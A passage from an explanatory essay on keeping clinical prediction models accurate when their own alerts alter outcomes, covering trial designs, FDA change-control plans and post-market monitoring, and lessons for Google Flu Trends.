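A cluster-randomised trial can separate the two. The hospital randomly assigns some wards to use the model and others to work without it. In the example where treatment prevents three-quarters of the events, the wards without the model would still have 40 events per 100 high-risk patients, and the wards with it would have ten. Comparing the wards measures the model's benefit, and the wards without it supply data for refitting that the alerts have not altered. But for every 100 high-risk patients on those wards, there would be 30 events that the model could have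 prevented. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

Another remedy is to predict the outcome under each treatment option. The model in the example would report a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and both figures could stay correct however many patients doctors treated. These risks are hard to estimate because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can therefore make a good treatment look harmful. Data from a randomised trial avoid this problem. An analyst using ordinary records has to assume that they contain every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

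An easier step is to record each alert, whether anyone saw it and how they responded. The simulation study recommends this because most proposed remedies depend on these records, and Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's advice. If far fewer events occur than predicted but staff ignored nearly all the alerts, the alerts can't be the main reason. The records don't show what would have happened without treatment, but they help an operator decide whether refitting is safe.

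### Rules on updating approved software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before they go on sale. If every update required a new application, manufacturers might avoid useful ones, so FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

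The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reported the first final version of FDA's guidance in December 2024, and FDA issued the current version in August 2025. It applies to all three main routes by which FDA authorises devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

A quarterly intercept correction would fit such a plan well. The manufacturer could state in advance how many patients it will use, how it will estimate the correction and what calibration the new version must achieve on later patients. Continual refitting is harder to specify because nobody can list the resulting coefficients beforehand. If the model's alerts prevent events, a plan that requires predictions to match observed outcomes could lead the manufacturer to make the wrong correction.

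FDA has moved more slowly on monitoring after approval. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect drift, with answers due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it also asked about monitoring (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). Neither document sets binding rules. As of October 2026, AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

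*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported on 6 December that FDA had awarded a contract for a system to track AI devices in use, apparently to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. By then, FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but regulators had no central way to follow their performance. As of early December 2026, manufacturers can use an established process to get updates approved in advance, but the national system for identifying which devices need updates is still at an early stage.

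*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, found that it is often unclear who should monitor a model after a hospital introduces it.

### Which practices would have suited GFT

Google could have tried smaller updates before replacing most of GFT's queries. GFT's formula had only one input, so correcting the intercept and slope would have been the same as refitting it. Google's options were therefore to leave the model unchanged, correct the intercept, refit both the intercept and slope, or choose new queries. Correcting the intercept based on the winter of 2011–12 would have removed part of the January 2013 overestimate.

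Closed testing would have needed changes to work for GFT. Its likelihood ratio test treats patients as independent, but GFT's errors were autocorrelated, so using the test would have led to too many updates. Google could instead have compared the possible corrections on whole seasons that it had not used to estimate them.

A written change plan would have suited GFT. Before each season, Google could have stated what error would trigger an update, which data it would use and how accurate the new version had to be. It could then have run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks and published both sets of estimates. Google had published no such standard when it let the annual updates lapse.

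Calibration checks on separate groups of patients would not have worked for Google Flu Trends, because it had no outcomes for individual searchers. It also had too few weekly figures for adaptive windows.

GFT had little need for the remedies against feedback. Balcarcel and colleagues give the weather as an example of something a forecast can't change, and the current week's flu is similar. An official who acted on GFT's estimate might have prevented some later infections, but could not have changed how many people had already gone to the doctor. The CDC's figures therefore remained a fair test of the estimates, and Google could refit the model on them without the risk a hospital takes when it refits a model on outcomes that the model's own alerts have changed.

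GFT's estimates could have affected its own input. In January 2013, *Slate* reported that GFT was showing the worst flu season on record, which may have led some healthy readers to search for flu. Their searches would have raised the next estimates without raising the number of doctor visits. Nobody has measured this effect, and it was probably small compared with the effect of other flu news. Unlike the feedback in hospitals, it would have left the outcome data intact, so it would have appeared as part of GFT's error in a comparison with the CDC's next report.
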